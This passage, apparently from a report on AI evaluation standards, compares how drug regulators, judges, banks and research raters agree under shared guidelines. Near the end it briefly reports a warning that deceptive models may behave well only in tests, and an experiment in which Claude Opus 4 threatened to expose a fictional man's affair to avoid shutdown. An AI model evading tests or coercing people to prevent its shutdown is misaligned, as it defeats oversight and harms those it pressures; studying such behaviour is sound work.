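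Most medicines regulators seem to follow the guidelines they share. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) commissioned a survey of 19 regulators and 26 drug companies about 64 guidelines, and Citeline's *ICH Guidelines* reports that compliance was strong. Eglovitch (2024), in *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation*, adds that the companies' answers mostly matched what the regulators had said about themselves. AI evaluators have no comparable evidence that people follow their guidelines. But the survey measured whether agencies use the guidelines, and two agencies could use all 64 and still reach opposite verdicts on a drug.

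### How often the FDA and the EMA agree

Kashoki and colleagues compared the decisions of the FDA and EMA on 107 new drug applications from 2014 to 2016. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, summarise the result as 91–98% agreement, with most disagreements about whether the drug worked.

That level of agreement is less impressive than it looks, because agencies approve most of the drugs that companies submit. Canada's regulator approved 257 of the 272 new drugs it considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022, or about 94%. If the FDA and the EMA each approved drugs at that rate, agreement of 91% would mean a kappa of only about 0.14, and agreement of 98% a kappa of about 0.81. The American and European approval rates may differ, but agreement of 91% to 98% could reflect anything from almost no shared judgement about bad drugs to a great deal.

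Lau and Seifert's own comparison seems to show much less agreement. From 2013 to 2023, the FDA approved 583 new drugs and the EMA approved 424. Both agencies approved 347, only the FDA approved 185, and only the EMA approved 42. Of the 574 drugs in these three groups, 60% had both approvals.

This figure doesn't measure how often the regulators agree, because a drug that only the FDA approved may never have been submitted in Europe. The FDA-only group also includes 43 drugs from 2023, about twice as many as in any earlier year, and the EMA may well have approved some of those after the study ended. Nine of the 42 EMA-only drugs were for COVID-19, probably because the FDA had allowed several COVID-19 products under emergency powers, which don't count as full approval.

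### How the choice of drugs changes the answer

Studies of agreement often start with drugs that one agency has already approved, since these are easy to find. Suppose that companies submit 100 drugs to agencies A and B:

| | B approves | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A approves | 70 | 10 |
| A refuses | 10 | 10 |

The agencies agree on 80 of the 100 drugs. A researcher who looked only at the drugs A approved would find agreement on 70 of 80, or 88%. One who looked only at the drugs both agencies approved would find 100% agreement, and one who looked only at the drugs A refused would find agreement on 10 of 20, or 50%.

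Lexchin (2023), in *New drug submissions in Canada*, examined the 15 new drug submissions that Health Canada had rejected or the makers had withdrawn, usually after the regulator found problems with the data. Seven of the 15 drugs appeared in the FDA's records, and the FDA had approved all seven.

The FDA and Health Canada may not have disagreed about all of these drugs. The FDA doesn't publish its rejections, so any drug that both agencies had turned down would be among the eight that Lexchin couldn't find. The EMA does publish all its outcomes. Of the ten drugs that both it and Health Canada had reviewed, the EMA approved six and rejected two, and companies withdrew the other two.

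Lexchin's study is more informative about why agencies disagree. He checked whether the agencies had similar evidence, based on factors such as the number of main trials, their design and the number of patients. In four of the seven American cases, the evidence was similar but the outcomes differed. Canada and Europe had similar evidence in five cases and reached different outcomes in two of them. Similar evidence can therefore lead to different decisions, but the study can't show how often this happens, since it looked only at 15 drugs chosen because Canada did not approve them.

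### Cancer drugs approved first in the United States

In *FDA first to global follow-on*, Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026) examined 36 uses of new cancer drugs that the FDA was the first to approve, between 2019 and 2023. All 36 went through accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on preliminary evidence while the company does further trials. Kim and colleagues then checked whether the EMA and the Australian and Japanese agencies had approved the same uses by January 2025.

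A case counted as fully concordant only if the second agency also used an expedited route and relied on the same main trials. The agency also had to match the FDA on the outcome measure, the group of patients analysed, and the cut-off date for including data.

| How the later approval compared with the FDA's | Europe | Australia | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedited, same trials, same analysis | 1 | 5 | 0 |
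| Expedited, same trials, analysis differs | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| Standard, same trials, same analysis | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard, same trials, analysis differs | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Standard, different trials | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total assessed | 28 | 18 | 15 |

In Australia, 28% of the assessed cases were fully concordant. In Europe, 68% were expedited approvals based on the same trials but with at least one difference in the analysis. Every case in the table is an approval, so these figures measure how similarly the agencies reached approval, not how often they agreed on whether to approve.

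The agencies nearly always used the same outcome measure as the FDA. They differed mostly in which data and which patients they considered. When the EMA relied on the same trials as the FDA, it used a different data cut-off date in 21 of 24 cases, usually a later one. Kim and colleagues give the median gap as 193 days in one place and 136 in another. The later dates may be partly because European reviews took about twice as long (a median of 419 days, compared with 214), which gave companies time to submit newer results. An agency that approves a drug after waiting for another six months of data has reached the same decision as the FDA, though it may have been less willing to act on the earlier data. Japan's agency differed mainly over patients, because it often wanted a separate analysis of people treated in Japan.

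Australia's agency agreed most closely with the FDA, but perhaps not independently. One scheme lets it base its assessment on a trusted foreign regulator's decision, and Kim and colleagues think the five fully concordant cases fit this explanation. Like the European agencies' shared view of glyphosate, agreement reached this way isn't independent confirmation.

The table leaves out the drugs that each agency had not approved by the end of the study: eight of the 36 for Europe, 16 for Australia and 21 for Japan. Kim and colleagues couldn't tell how many of these the agencies had rejected, how many were still under review, and how many no company had submitted. Agreement with the FDA about approval could therefore be between 78% and 100% for Europe, and between 42% and 100% for Japan. The sample also excludes any drug that the FDA turned down and another agency accepted, because the FDA had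 approved all 36.

### When the evidence is weak or the question is narrow

The FDA and the EMA seem to agree less when the evidence is weak. Some companies apply with only single-arm trials, which have no comparison group. Mahlich, Riou and Verry (2023), in *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation*, cite a study of 44 such applications that went to both agencies between 1999 and 2014. The FDA rejected one and the EMA rejected nine.

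The agencies therefore agreed on at most 36 of the 44, or 82%. Agreement on rejections, calculated as it was for Osprey's evaluators, was at most 20%, because the agencies made ten rejections between them and can have had only one in common. The EMA was the stricter agency in almost all the disagreements, whereas random error would have produced a more even split.

In another study, the agencies answered a narrower question and agreed more often than chance would explain. For many new drugs, US and EU law both require companies to plan studies in children unless the regulator grants a waiver. *Mandatory requirements for pediatric drug development in the EU and the US* (Christiansen, De Bruin and Hallgreen, 2022) compared these decisions for each approved use, or "indication", of drugs approved in both places from 2010 to 2018. Each decision was a full waiver, a plan for some age groups, or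 a plan for all children.

Both laws applied to 131 indications, and the two agencies made similar decisions on 109 of them, or 83%. They agreed on 19 plans for all children and 56 for some age groups, which leaves 34 shared waivers. With decisions spread across these three outcomes, kappa is roughly 0.7. That is good agreement, and probably a higher kappa than in some of the studies with higher percentage agreement.

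Christiansen and colleagues don't claim that harmonisation caused the agreement. The agencies have held regular meetings about children's studies since 2007, so some of the agreement may come from discussing cases. The study also compared only the type of plan and the ages it covered, and two plans for teenagers could still involve quite different trials.

The agencies' decisions differed far more where their laws differed. American law exempted drugs for rare diseases, which removed 101 indications from the comparison, and the EU required a plan for 60 of those. The FDA had no power under that law to require a study in these cases, so the differences did not reflect a disagreement about the science.

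### Aducanumab

Agencies with the same evidence can reach very different decisions, as they did on aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen, an American company, tested it in two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested that neither would succeed. A later analysis of more complete data found that patients on the high dose had declined slightly more slowly than those on a placebo in one trial, but not in the other. In both trials, the drug had removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

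The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021. (Lexchin's table has 6 July, apparently because the day and month were swapped.) The EMA's expert committee recommended refusal that December. Biogen withdrew its application in April 2022, before the European Commission had made a final decision, so Europe never formally refused the drug. Biogen soon withdrew in Canada too, after Health Canada had concluded that the data on efficacy and safety did not support a clinical benefit.

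The FDA and the EMA reviewed the same two trials. Both accepted that the drug removed amyloid and that the trials conflicted on whether patients did better. They disagreed about what the loss of amyloid meant. The FDA considered it "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, which is the test for accelerated approval. The EMA's committee thought that nobody had established that link, and it was also worried about swelling and bleeding in some patients' brains.

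Differences in the data the agencies had explain a good deal of their disagreement about the cancer drugs, but probably not much of it about aducanumab. The aducanumab trials had ended before Biogen applied to any regulator, so the EMA had little extra follow-up to wait for. Lexchin also classed the evidence that Canada's regulator saw as similar to what the FDA and the EMA had seen, although his check was too coarse to detect every difference between the files.

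Different legal routes may have contributed to the agencies' different decisions. The FDA could rely on a stand-in measure such as amyloid because accelerated approval allows it. The EU also has a route for promising drugs with incomplete data, conditional authorisation, which the EMA used for 20 of the 28 cancer drugs in Kim and colleagues' study, but its tests are different. Still, an agency's route is partly its own choice. Lexchin cites a study of 21 uses of cancer drugs that both agencies had approved, mostly on identical trials. In 57% of them, one agency had used an expedited route and the other the ordinary one. The law allowed the FDA to give aducanumab accelerated approval, but it doesn't explain why the agency turned to that route late in a review spent mostly considering ordinary approval.

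The best of the three explanations seems to be that the FDA was more willing to accept uncertainty. This fits the figures on single-arm trials and a decision to approve first and ask for proof later. Two agencies can also differ in this way without either making a mistake, if one thinks it worse to withhold a useful drug and the other to approve a useless one.

The source of this difference in attitude is less clear. Mahlich and colleagues hypothesise that it comes from philosophy, with Americans following Adam Smith's faith in individual choice and continental Europeans following Hegel's faith in the state. Aducanumab doesn't fit this explanation well, because Canada, which they put in the "Anglo-Saxon" group, sided with Europe. The FDA also isn't always the more permissive agency. Lexchin cites a study of 37 drugs with novel mechanisms that were approved first in Europe or Canada. The FDA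 had initially rejected 12 of them on safety grounds.

The FDA was also divided. Its statisticians were unconvinced by the trials, and none of the 11 outside advisers it consulted in November 2020 voted to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. The FDA might have refused the drug under the same law and guidelines if other people had been in charge. One case isn't enough to tell whether a decision reflects an agency's general attitude or the views of the few people who made it.

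### Would a shared decision rule have helped?

Aducanumab is good evidence that shared guidance on running trials and presenting results doesn't guarantee the same decision. ICH had standardised nearly every step before the point where the agencies disagreed, but nothing after it. An AI guideline that covered testing and reporting equally well would still leave evaluators free to reach different judgements from the same results.

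But the case is famous because it was unusual, so it is weak evidence of how often the lack of a shared decision rule matters. Without such a rule, the FDA and the EMA still agreed on at least 91% of the 107 applications. Agencies with quite different attitudes to uncertainty should reach the same verdict when a drug clearly works or clearly doesn't. A missing rule is more likely to matter for borderline drugs, and the single-arm trials suggest that these are more common when the evidence is limited. These studies also don't show how much ICH's guidelines helped, because none compares the agencies with similar ones that worked without the guidelines.

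A shared rule might not have made the FDA and the EMA agree about aducanumab. If ICH had told its members to accept any stand-in measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit, the two agencies could still have disagreed about whether amyloid was one. To force the same decision, ICH would have had to specify whether removing amyloid was enough for approval. The agencies would then have agreed without knowing any more about whether the drug helped patients.

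## Whether binding force or precise wording makes the difference

No international body could order the FDA or the EMA to accept a particular view of amyloid, and most AI guidelines have even less hold over the people who use them. When evaluators disagree, it is natural to blame this freedom. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has to follow a voluntary guideline.
2. Some evaluators therefore follow it, others ignore it and others follow only parts of it, so their practice varies.
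3. Because their practice varies, they reach different judgements about the same system.

If this is right, the remedy is to make the guideline binding. The companies that kept only about half of their White House commitments seem to be an example of the problem.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, although the EU's code has a law behind it. The second is less certain. Most medicines regulators follow guidelines they could have avoided by staying out of ICH, so people don't always need to be forced. Evaluators who are willing to follow guidance can also differ in practice. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that there are now so many AI principles, standards and codes that companies are unsure which to comply with.

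The third premise leaves out disagreement caused by choices that a guideline allows. Osprey's two evaluators followed the same guideline but reported 30% and 83%, because it let them choose the scoring rule. A law requiring them to follow the guideline would not have changed either result, since both already followed it.

### A compulsory checklist for animal studies

The ARRIVE guidelines, published in 2010, list what a paper about an animal experiment should report, such as the species, the living conditions and whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random. Many journals endorsed the guidelines, but reporting hardly improved. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested whether requiring researchers to fill in a checklist would improve it.

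The trial took place at PLOS ONE, a large online journal, and covered 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015. Half of the researchers, chosen at random, received an email saying that their paper could not advance until they completed an ARRIVE checklist and gave the page where they had addressed each item. The journal handled the other papers as usual. The researchers, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the trial.

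Trained assessors who did not know which group each paper belonged to then scored the 672 papers that the journal accepted. No paper in either group complied fully. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items in the ordinary group and 39.5% in the checklist group. The checklist group did clearly better on only one of the 38 items. In that group, 74% of papers gave details of the animals' care, such as food and lighting, compared with 52% in the ordinary group.

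Full compliance was a nearly impossible target, since only one paper out of 671 met the item on the animals' characteristics and health. The results for single items are more informative, and most of the small differences favoured the checklist. But the effect was far smaller than the researchers had thought would justify the extra work.

The journal did little to enforce its compulsory checklist. It let 31 papers through without one, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. The trial is therefore good evidence that stating a requirement in an email achieves little, but it didn't test what a journal could achieve by refusing to publish. Reporting did improve at the *Nature* journals after they introduced their own checklist, which involved much more work by editors, but the studies that found this weren't randomised. Giving people more information about their own performance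 may not be enough either. *A multifaceted feedback strategy alone does not improve the adherence* reports this result from a trial that randomised Dutch intensive care units to receive either standard feedback reports or a more elaborate feedback programme.

The trial at PLOS ONE also shows that better adherence can make practice less uniform. The share of papers that reported whether the animals had been assigned at random was 29% in the ordinary group and 42% in the checklist group (the researchers didn't test whether this difference could be chance). If *p* is the share of papers that report something, the chance that two randomly chosen papers match, because both report it or neither does, is:

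*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

This falls from 59% to 51% for random assignment and rises from 50% to 62% for animal care. Practice is quite uniform when hardly anybody follows a guideline, and it becomes more varied as people start to comply, until about half of them do. An early campaign to get AI evaluators to follow a guideline could therefore make their methods better but less comparable.

### Chemical companies and the "velvet glove"

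The best evidence for the argument from voluntariness probably comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 recommended practices. Members of the association had to adopt the programme, but membership was voluntary. Each company assessed its own progress. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but had not expelled any.

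King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 plants from about 1,500 companies reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

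In one analysis, members improved more slowly than other companies, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. In another, which allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this analysis could detect an effect only through the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis showed any sign that the programme helped. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace.

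Members did improve, since the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. King and Lenox also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 than they were. But companies that polluted more than their competitors were more likely to join, which fits the suspicion that some joined more for the programme's good name than to follow its rules. King and Lenox conclude that it is hard to keep self-regulation effective without explicit sanctions.

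The codes were vague as well as unenforced, so we can't tell from the study which mattered more. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Even a court could have required very little of a company under that wording. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare companies under a precise voluntary code with companies under a vague compulsory one.

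King and Lenox contrast the chemical companies with American nuclear power operators, whose self-regulation seems to have worked much better. The nuclear operators were backed by a government regulator that could shut down a plant, but there were also fewer of them and they competed less. Responsible Care later became stricter. Basta, writing in the trade press, describes mandatory compliance and auditing as part of the programme, so the disappointing results apply to its early years.

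### When sentencing guidelines stopped binding judges

The evidence on Responsible Care covers what companies did, but not whether they would have judged the same case alike. American federal judges are a closer comparison with AI evaluators because they are trained people who apply a shared guideline to individual cases. In 2005 that guideline stopped being binding, while its text stayed largely the same.

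Before the federal sentencing guidelines, a defendant's sentence could depend heavily on the judge. In a 1974 study, one judge would have given a defendant three years and another would have given the same defendant twenty. Congress created a commission to write the guidelines, which took effect in 1987. A judge assesses the seriousness of the offence and the length of the defendant's criminal record, and the guidelines give a range of months for the sentence. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) cites a study of 25 cities which found that the expected difference between two judges' sentences then fell from 17% to 11%, or from 4.9 months to 3.9. The guidelines introduced precise instructions and an obligation to follow them at the same time, so either could have caused the fall.

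In *United States v. Booker*, decided in January 2005, the Supreme Court removed only judges' obligation to follow the federal sentencing guidelines. The mandatory guidelines required judges to increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found, and the Court ruled that this violated the right to a jury trial. Judges still have to "consult" the guidelines, but Bissonnette (2006), in *"Consulting" the Federal Sentencing Guidelines After Booker*, notes that the Court didn't explain what that meant. Two rulings in December 2007 made it harder to overturn a sentence outside the guideline range and allowed judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the policy behind them.

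Yang matched sentencing records to individual judges, whom the official data don't identify. Most courthouses assign cases at random, so judges in the same courthouse should get similar cases on average. Large differences in their average sentences should therefore come from the judges. She tested whether assignment looked random and kept the 163 courthouses that passed, which had about 270,000 cases.

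Her measure is the extra time a defendant could expect from a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average. It captures level noise but not pattern noise, such as disagreement about which defendants deserve a harsh sentence.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Extra months, all prison sentences | Extra months, no mandatory minimum charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 – April 2003 | Binding | 2.6 | 1.6 |
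| May 2003 – January 2005 | Binding, with stricter appeals | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| January 2005 – November 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| December 2007 – September 2009 | Advisory, with looser appeals | 5.3 | 3.3 |

If judges' harshness follows a normal distribution, as Yang assumes, the average gap between two randomly chosen judges is about 1.13 times these figures. The gap for all prison sentences therefore grew from about 3 months to about 6. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), the published version of the study, covers almost 400,000 defendants and also concludes that differences between judges doubled.

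The timing in the 2013 draft makes it harder to attribute the whole increase to *Booker*. About half of it, 1.4 of the 2.7 months, came while the guidelines were still binding. That half came after Congress had told appeal courts to examine departures from the guidelines more strictly, which should have brought judges closer together. From the last binding period to the last advisory one, the figure rose by only a third, and the margins of error overlap.

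The last column fits the argument from voluntariness even less well. A mandatory minimum is a separate law that sets the lowest permitted sentence for a particular charge, and prosecutors decide whether to bring that charge. In cases without one, where judges had the most control, differences doubled before *Booker*, fell after it and then returned to about the level they had fallen from.

Other findings do suggest that legal force mattered. A harsher judge was 2.9% more likely than average to send a defendant to prison in the first period, 3.5% more likely just after *Booker* and almost 5% more likely after the rulings of 2007. Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under the binding version. If the earlier judges kept following the guidelines out of habit, the full effect of making a guideline voluntary could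 take a generation to appear. Cohen and Yang found that the sentencing gap between Black defendants and similar non-Black defendants was three months larger under Republican-appointed judges than under Democratic-appointed judges, and that such differences between the two groups of judges grew when judges had more discretion.

#### Discretion that moved elsewhere

Binding sentencing guidelines left more discretion than they seemed to. In *Booker Circumvention?*, Lynch (2019) describes earlier research that found lawyers and judges had got around them in a sizable minority of cases, often through plea bargains. They did so more often where the prescribed sentence was far from what local courts had considered normal.

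It could also have distorted the comparison over time, because Yang adjusted for the official seriousness of each offence. Under the binding guidelines, a lenient judge might have accepted a generous account of the facts, which lowered the official seriousness and therefore the sentence. The adjustment would have hidden that leniency. After *Booker*, the same judge could record the facts in full and openly give a sentence below the range, so the leniency would show up in the data. Some of the increase may therefore be disagreement that already existed before *Booker*.

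Prosecutors also have discretion. Yang found that they seemed to bring charges with mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge. A study quoted by the Washington State Sentencing Guidelines Commission concluded that these minimums had transferred discretion from judges to prosecutors. A binding rule for AI evaluators could similarly transfer discretion to developers. If a law fixed how evaluators must interpret a score but let the developer choose the test, the developer would make the important choice earlier, and it has more interest in the result than the evaluator does.

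#### Later evidence

Starr and Rehavi, in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013), object that most studies look at sentencing in isolation and ignore differences that arise earlier, in charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding. Their own data followed cases from arrest. The American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) quotes their conclusion that there was no evidence of a rise in racial disparity since the ruling. Harsh and lenient judges could move further apart while the average gap between Black and white defendants stayed the same, so this conclusion doesn't contradict Yang. But their objection to studying sentencing in isolation is a fair criticism of her method too.

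A later report compared judges in the same city. According to Law360, the differences between them grew in most of the cities, which supports Yang, but shrank in Oklahoma City. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared the median sentences of 873 judges from 2016 to 2020, all under the same advisory guidelines. In seven of the 159 courthouses, every judge had the same median, and in another 30 the medians were within six months of each other. In five, they differed by more than 60 months. Some of that spread must be due to chance, since a judge needed only 50 cases to be included, and a courthouse with more judges is more likely to have an extreme one. Still, judges under an advisory guideline can evidently agree closely in some places and very little in others.

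These findings suggest that removing the guidelines' legal force made judges less consistent, though the increase in inconsistency could be anywhere from slight to a doubling.

### Banks that had to follow the same rules

Even if binding force helps, it isn't enough to make judgements consistent. The riskier a bank's loans, the more capital it must hold to absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, writes common standards for these requirements, and national authorities turn them into law. A bank that breaks these laws can face severe penalties.

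Under the standards in force in the early 2010s, many large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default and the share of the loan that the bank would lose in a default. These banks all entered their estimates into the same formula. In 2013, the Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks gave their estimates for the same governments, banks and companies.

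The banks ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about how risky they were. At the extremes, these disagreements were large enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10% to 8% or 12%. Of the 32 banks, 22 were within one percentage point of the benchmark. The banks would have had a much higher intraclass correlation for consistency than for absolute agreement, like the two graders who ranked every model identically but whose scores were always two points apart.

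Some of this disagreement directly affected the result, because the formula makes the capital required for a loan proportional to the loss expected if it defaults. Two banks can both obey the law and agree exactly on how likely a loan is to default, but if one expects to lose 20% of the loan in a default and the other expects to lose 40%, the second must hold twice as much capital.

In another exercise published that year, the Committee also found wide variation in banks' estimates of trading risks. Banks calculated the capital needed for identical imaginary investment portfolios, and for one diversified portfolio the answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of the variation in both exercises arose because national regulators had applied the common standards differently. Neither exercise tested voluntary rules, under which the banks might well have differed more. But the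 remaining disagreement fairly clearly arose because the rules required banks to estimate a loss without specifying exactly how.

### The same tool with longer instructions

Two studies of medical researchers come closest to the opposite experiment, in which the wording changes and the legal force doesn't. Researchers who review clinical trials often use a tool called RoB 2 to judge whether a trial's result might be biased. It was developed for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and no law requires its use. Raters answer questions about five possible sources of bias: how the trial assigned patients, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, how the trial measured the outcome, and selective reporting. An algorithm uses the answers to suggest a verdict of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" for each source and for the overall result.

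In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2) showed low interrater reliability* (2020), Minozzi and colleagues had four experienced raters use the tool independently on results from 70 trials. Agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.16 for the overall verdict, compared with 0.45 for the question of how the trial had assigned patients. Each assessment took 28 minutes on average, so the raters weren't just being careless.

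The way RoB 2 combines its verdicts probably contributed to the disagreement between raters. Raters judge five sources of bias, and the overall verdict can't be better than the worst of those five judgements, so a disagreement about one source can change it. If two raters agreed on each source 85% of the time, and their disagreements were unrelated, they would agree on all five only 44% of the time. AI safety evaluators will face the same problem if they call a model unsafe when it fails any one of several tests.

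Minozzi and other colleagues then tried adding detail in a second study, *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved with the use of implementation instruction* (2022). They wrote instructions for one review, explaining how to answer the tool's questions about the trials in it. In a practice round without the instructions, the raters agreed on the overall verdict no more often than chance. With the instructions, kappa rose to about 0.4.

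That is a large improvement for a document with no legal force, but the instructions may not explain all of it. The raters had also gained practice and discussed their disagreements, and there was no comparison group that did both for as long without writing anything down. People who help to write instructions know what they meant by them, so a team that only received the document might improve less. A kappa of 0.4 still leaves plenty of disagreement, and the study measured whether the raters agreed, not whether they were right about the bias.

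For the ARRIVE trial, Hair and colleagues turned the 38 items into 108 more specific questions, and two assessors answered them independently for each paper. Kappa was 0.90 for whether the title named the species and −0.03 for whether the paper explicitly specified the "unit of analysis" for at least one statistical test. The assessors had the same training and were equally bound by their instructions on both questions, so binding force can't explain the difference. The kappa paradox may explain some of it, because kappa can be low despite high agreement if nearly all papers got the same answer to the second question. But the first question requires an assessor to find the species in the title, while the second requires them to understand a statistical idea and decide what counts as specifying it. Better drafting could probably raise the second kappa, though perhaps never to 0.90.

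### What precision costs

Evaluators agree most reliably when the rules leave nothing to their judgement. The first Basel standards, from 1988, came close to this by giving nearly every loan to a private company the same risk weight of 100%, so two banks with the same loans would calculate the same capital requirement. But a loan to a company close to collapse also required as much capital as a loan to one of the safest companies. Since the weaker company would pay more interest, the rule gave banks a reason to prefer lending to it.

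The Committee let banks use their own models partly to fix this, but that led to the disagreements it found in 2013. In 2017 it partly reversed the change by revising the standards so that a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a simpler standard method gives. Suppose the standard method gives 100 for two banks with identical loans, while one bank's model gives 60 and the other's gives 80. The floor raises the first to 72.5 and leaves the second at 80, which reduces the gap from 20 to 7.5. The banks agree more whatever the correct figure is, but the first bank's figure becomes more accurate if the correct one was 85 and less accurate if it was 60.

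The sentencing guidelines had a similar problem. They originally treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. This rule was precise, and judges who applied it would reach similar sentences, but many of them thought it was unjust. One of the 2007 rulings let them depart from it for that reason. Yang reports that when the Sentencing Commission surveyed federal judges in 2010, 75% said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing and 3% preferred the mandatory one. Judges are likely to favor having discretion, but they had also seen more cases than anyone else in which the rule gave a bad result.

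Whether a precise rule is worth adopting depends on how much disagreement it removes and how much bias it adds. Suppose evaluators' scores for Osprey have a standard deviation of 15 points around the correct score, and a rigid rule about prompts would reduce this to 5. The rule would lower the variance from 225 to 25. By the earlier formula for mean squared error, it would make a typical evaluator more accurate as long as the bias it adds is less than √200, or about 14 points.

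If a regulator averages the scores of four independent evaluators, the variance falls to a quarter, from 225 to about 56 without the rule and from 25 to about 6 with it, but averaging does not reduce any bias that all four share. The rule is now worth having only if it adds less than about 7 points of bias. A regulator who can afford several evaluators should therefore want less rigid rules than one who relies on a single evaluator.

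A guideline can specify some details with almost no loss of accuracy, such as the answer-extraction settings that contributed to the differences between the institutes' maths scores in the Network's first joint exercise. Evaluators may, however, need to adapt prompts to the model. A guideline that prescribed the answer-extraction software but left the prompt open would limit accidental differences between evaluators while allowing those that may be justified.

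## How verifiability changes agreement

A precisely worded guideline helps only if evaluators can check whether a system meets it. The assessors in the ARRIVE trial could read a paper's title to see whether it named the species, but an evaluator deciding whether Osprey will behave well after release has nothing comparable to look at.

Verifiability is the extent to which someone other than the person making a claim can check it with reasonable effort. They can check it by inspection (looking at the evidence behind it, such as a test log), repetition (running the test again), or feedback (learning later from events whether the claim was right). Some claims allow only some of these checks. For example, a weather forecaster gets feedback within a day but can't repeat the day's weather.

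| Claim about Osprey | Inspection | Repetition | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We ran this hacking test" | Yes, from the logs | No, since a new run doesn't prove that an earlier one happened | Hardly any |
| "It solved 30% of the puzzles" | Yes, from its answers | Yes, within the margin of chance | Hardly any, but repetition makes up for it |
| "Thieves could not copy its weights" | Only from inside the company | Yes, by attempting a theft | Only if somebody steals them and the company notices |
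| "It can't break into a hospital's network" | Partly | Yes, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester did badly | Can prove the claim wrong but not right |
| "Its safeguards make it safe enough to sell" | The reasoning, but not what counts as "enough" | Attacks on the safeguards, yes | Only harm that somebody traces to Osprey |
| "It would not misbehave when deployed" | Very little | Only in tests, which it may recognise | Only misbehaviour that somebody notices |

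Repeating a test proves little about how Osprey would behave when deployed. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Ten evaluators could then repeat the test, agree perfectly and all be wrong about how the model behaves in use. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that even without deception, it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test.

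### Why checking might produce agreement

The case that checkable criteria lead to agreement assumes that evaluators who can check something will work from the same facts, and that evaluators with the same facts and the same guideline will reach the same judgement. The case for feedback also assumes that evaluators who learn of their mistakes will correct them, and that these corrections will bring their judgements closer together.

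Evaluators may work from different facts even when the same facts are available to all of them. The ESG agencies' scores differed even on who chaired a company's board, which anyone could look up, and nobody at PLOS ONE compared the completed checklists with the papers.

The premise about reaching the same judgement is even weaker. The three psychiatrists in the mental health study read the same responses and barely agreed. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a similar disagreement over an Anthropic experiment. The researchers gave AI models access to the emails of a fictional man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, thought this mostly showed how easily researchers can steer a model towards a result that makes headlines. Aengus Lynch, who led the study,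 said the team had deliberately closed off the model's other options to demonstrate what the risk looks like. Neither disputed what the model wrote, but they disagreed about what it implied for ordinary use, which the transcripts couldn't settle.

### Thirty security scores

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a framework designed to remove as much judgement as possible from security assessments. The framework lists 62 controls, such as a limit on how often users can query a model. An assessor looks for each control in designated files and scores it from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Software then uses the scores to rate how feasible various attacks are. The same scores always give the same ratings, so two assessors' ratings can differ only if their scores differ.

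Two assessors independently scored 15 of the controls on KServe and vLLM, two open-source projects for running AI models. Both used the same version of each project and the same list of permitted files. They gave identical scores in 18 of the 30 cases (60%) and were within one level of each other in 29 (96.7%). Kappa was 0.41 when every disagreement counted equally and 0.73 when a two-level gap counted four times as much as a one-level gap.

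The 96.7% rate of agreement within one level overstates how consistent the assessors were. Given how often each assessor used each score, they would have agreed that closely about 68% of the time by chance. In half of the 18 exact matches, both assessors gave a 0. When at least one of them gave a score above 0, they agreed exactly in only 9 of 21 cases.

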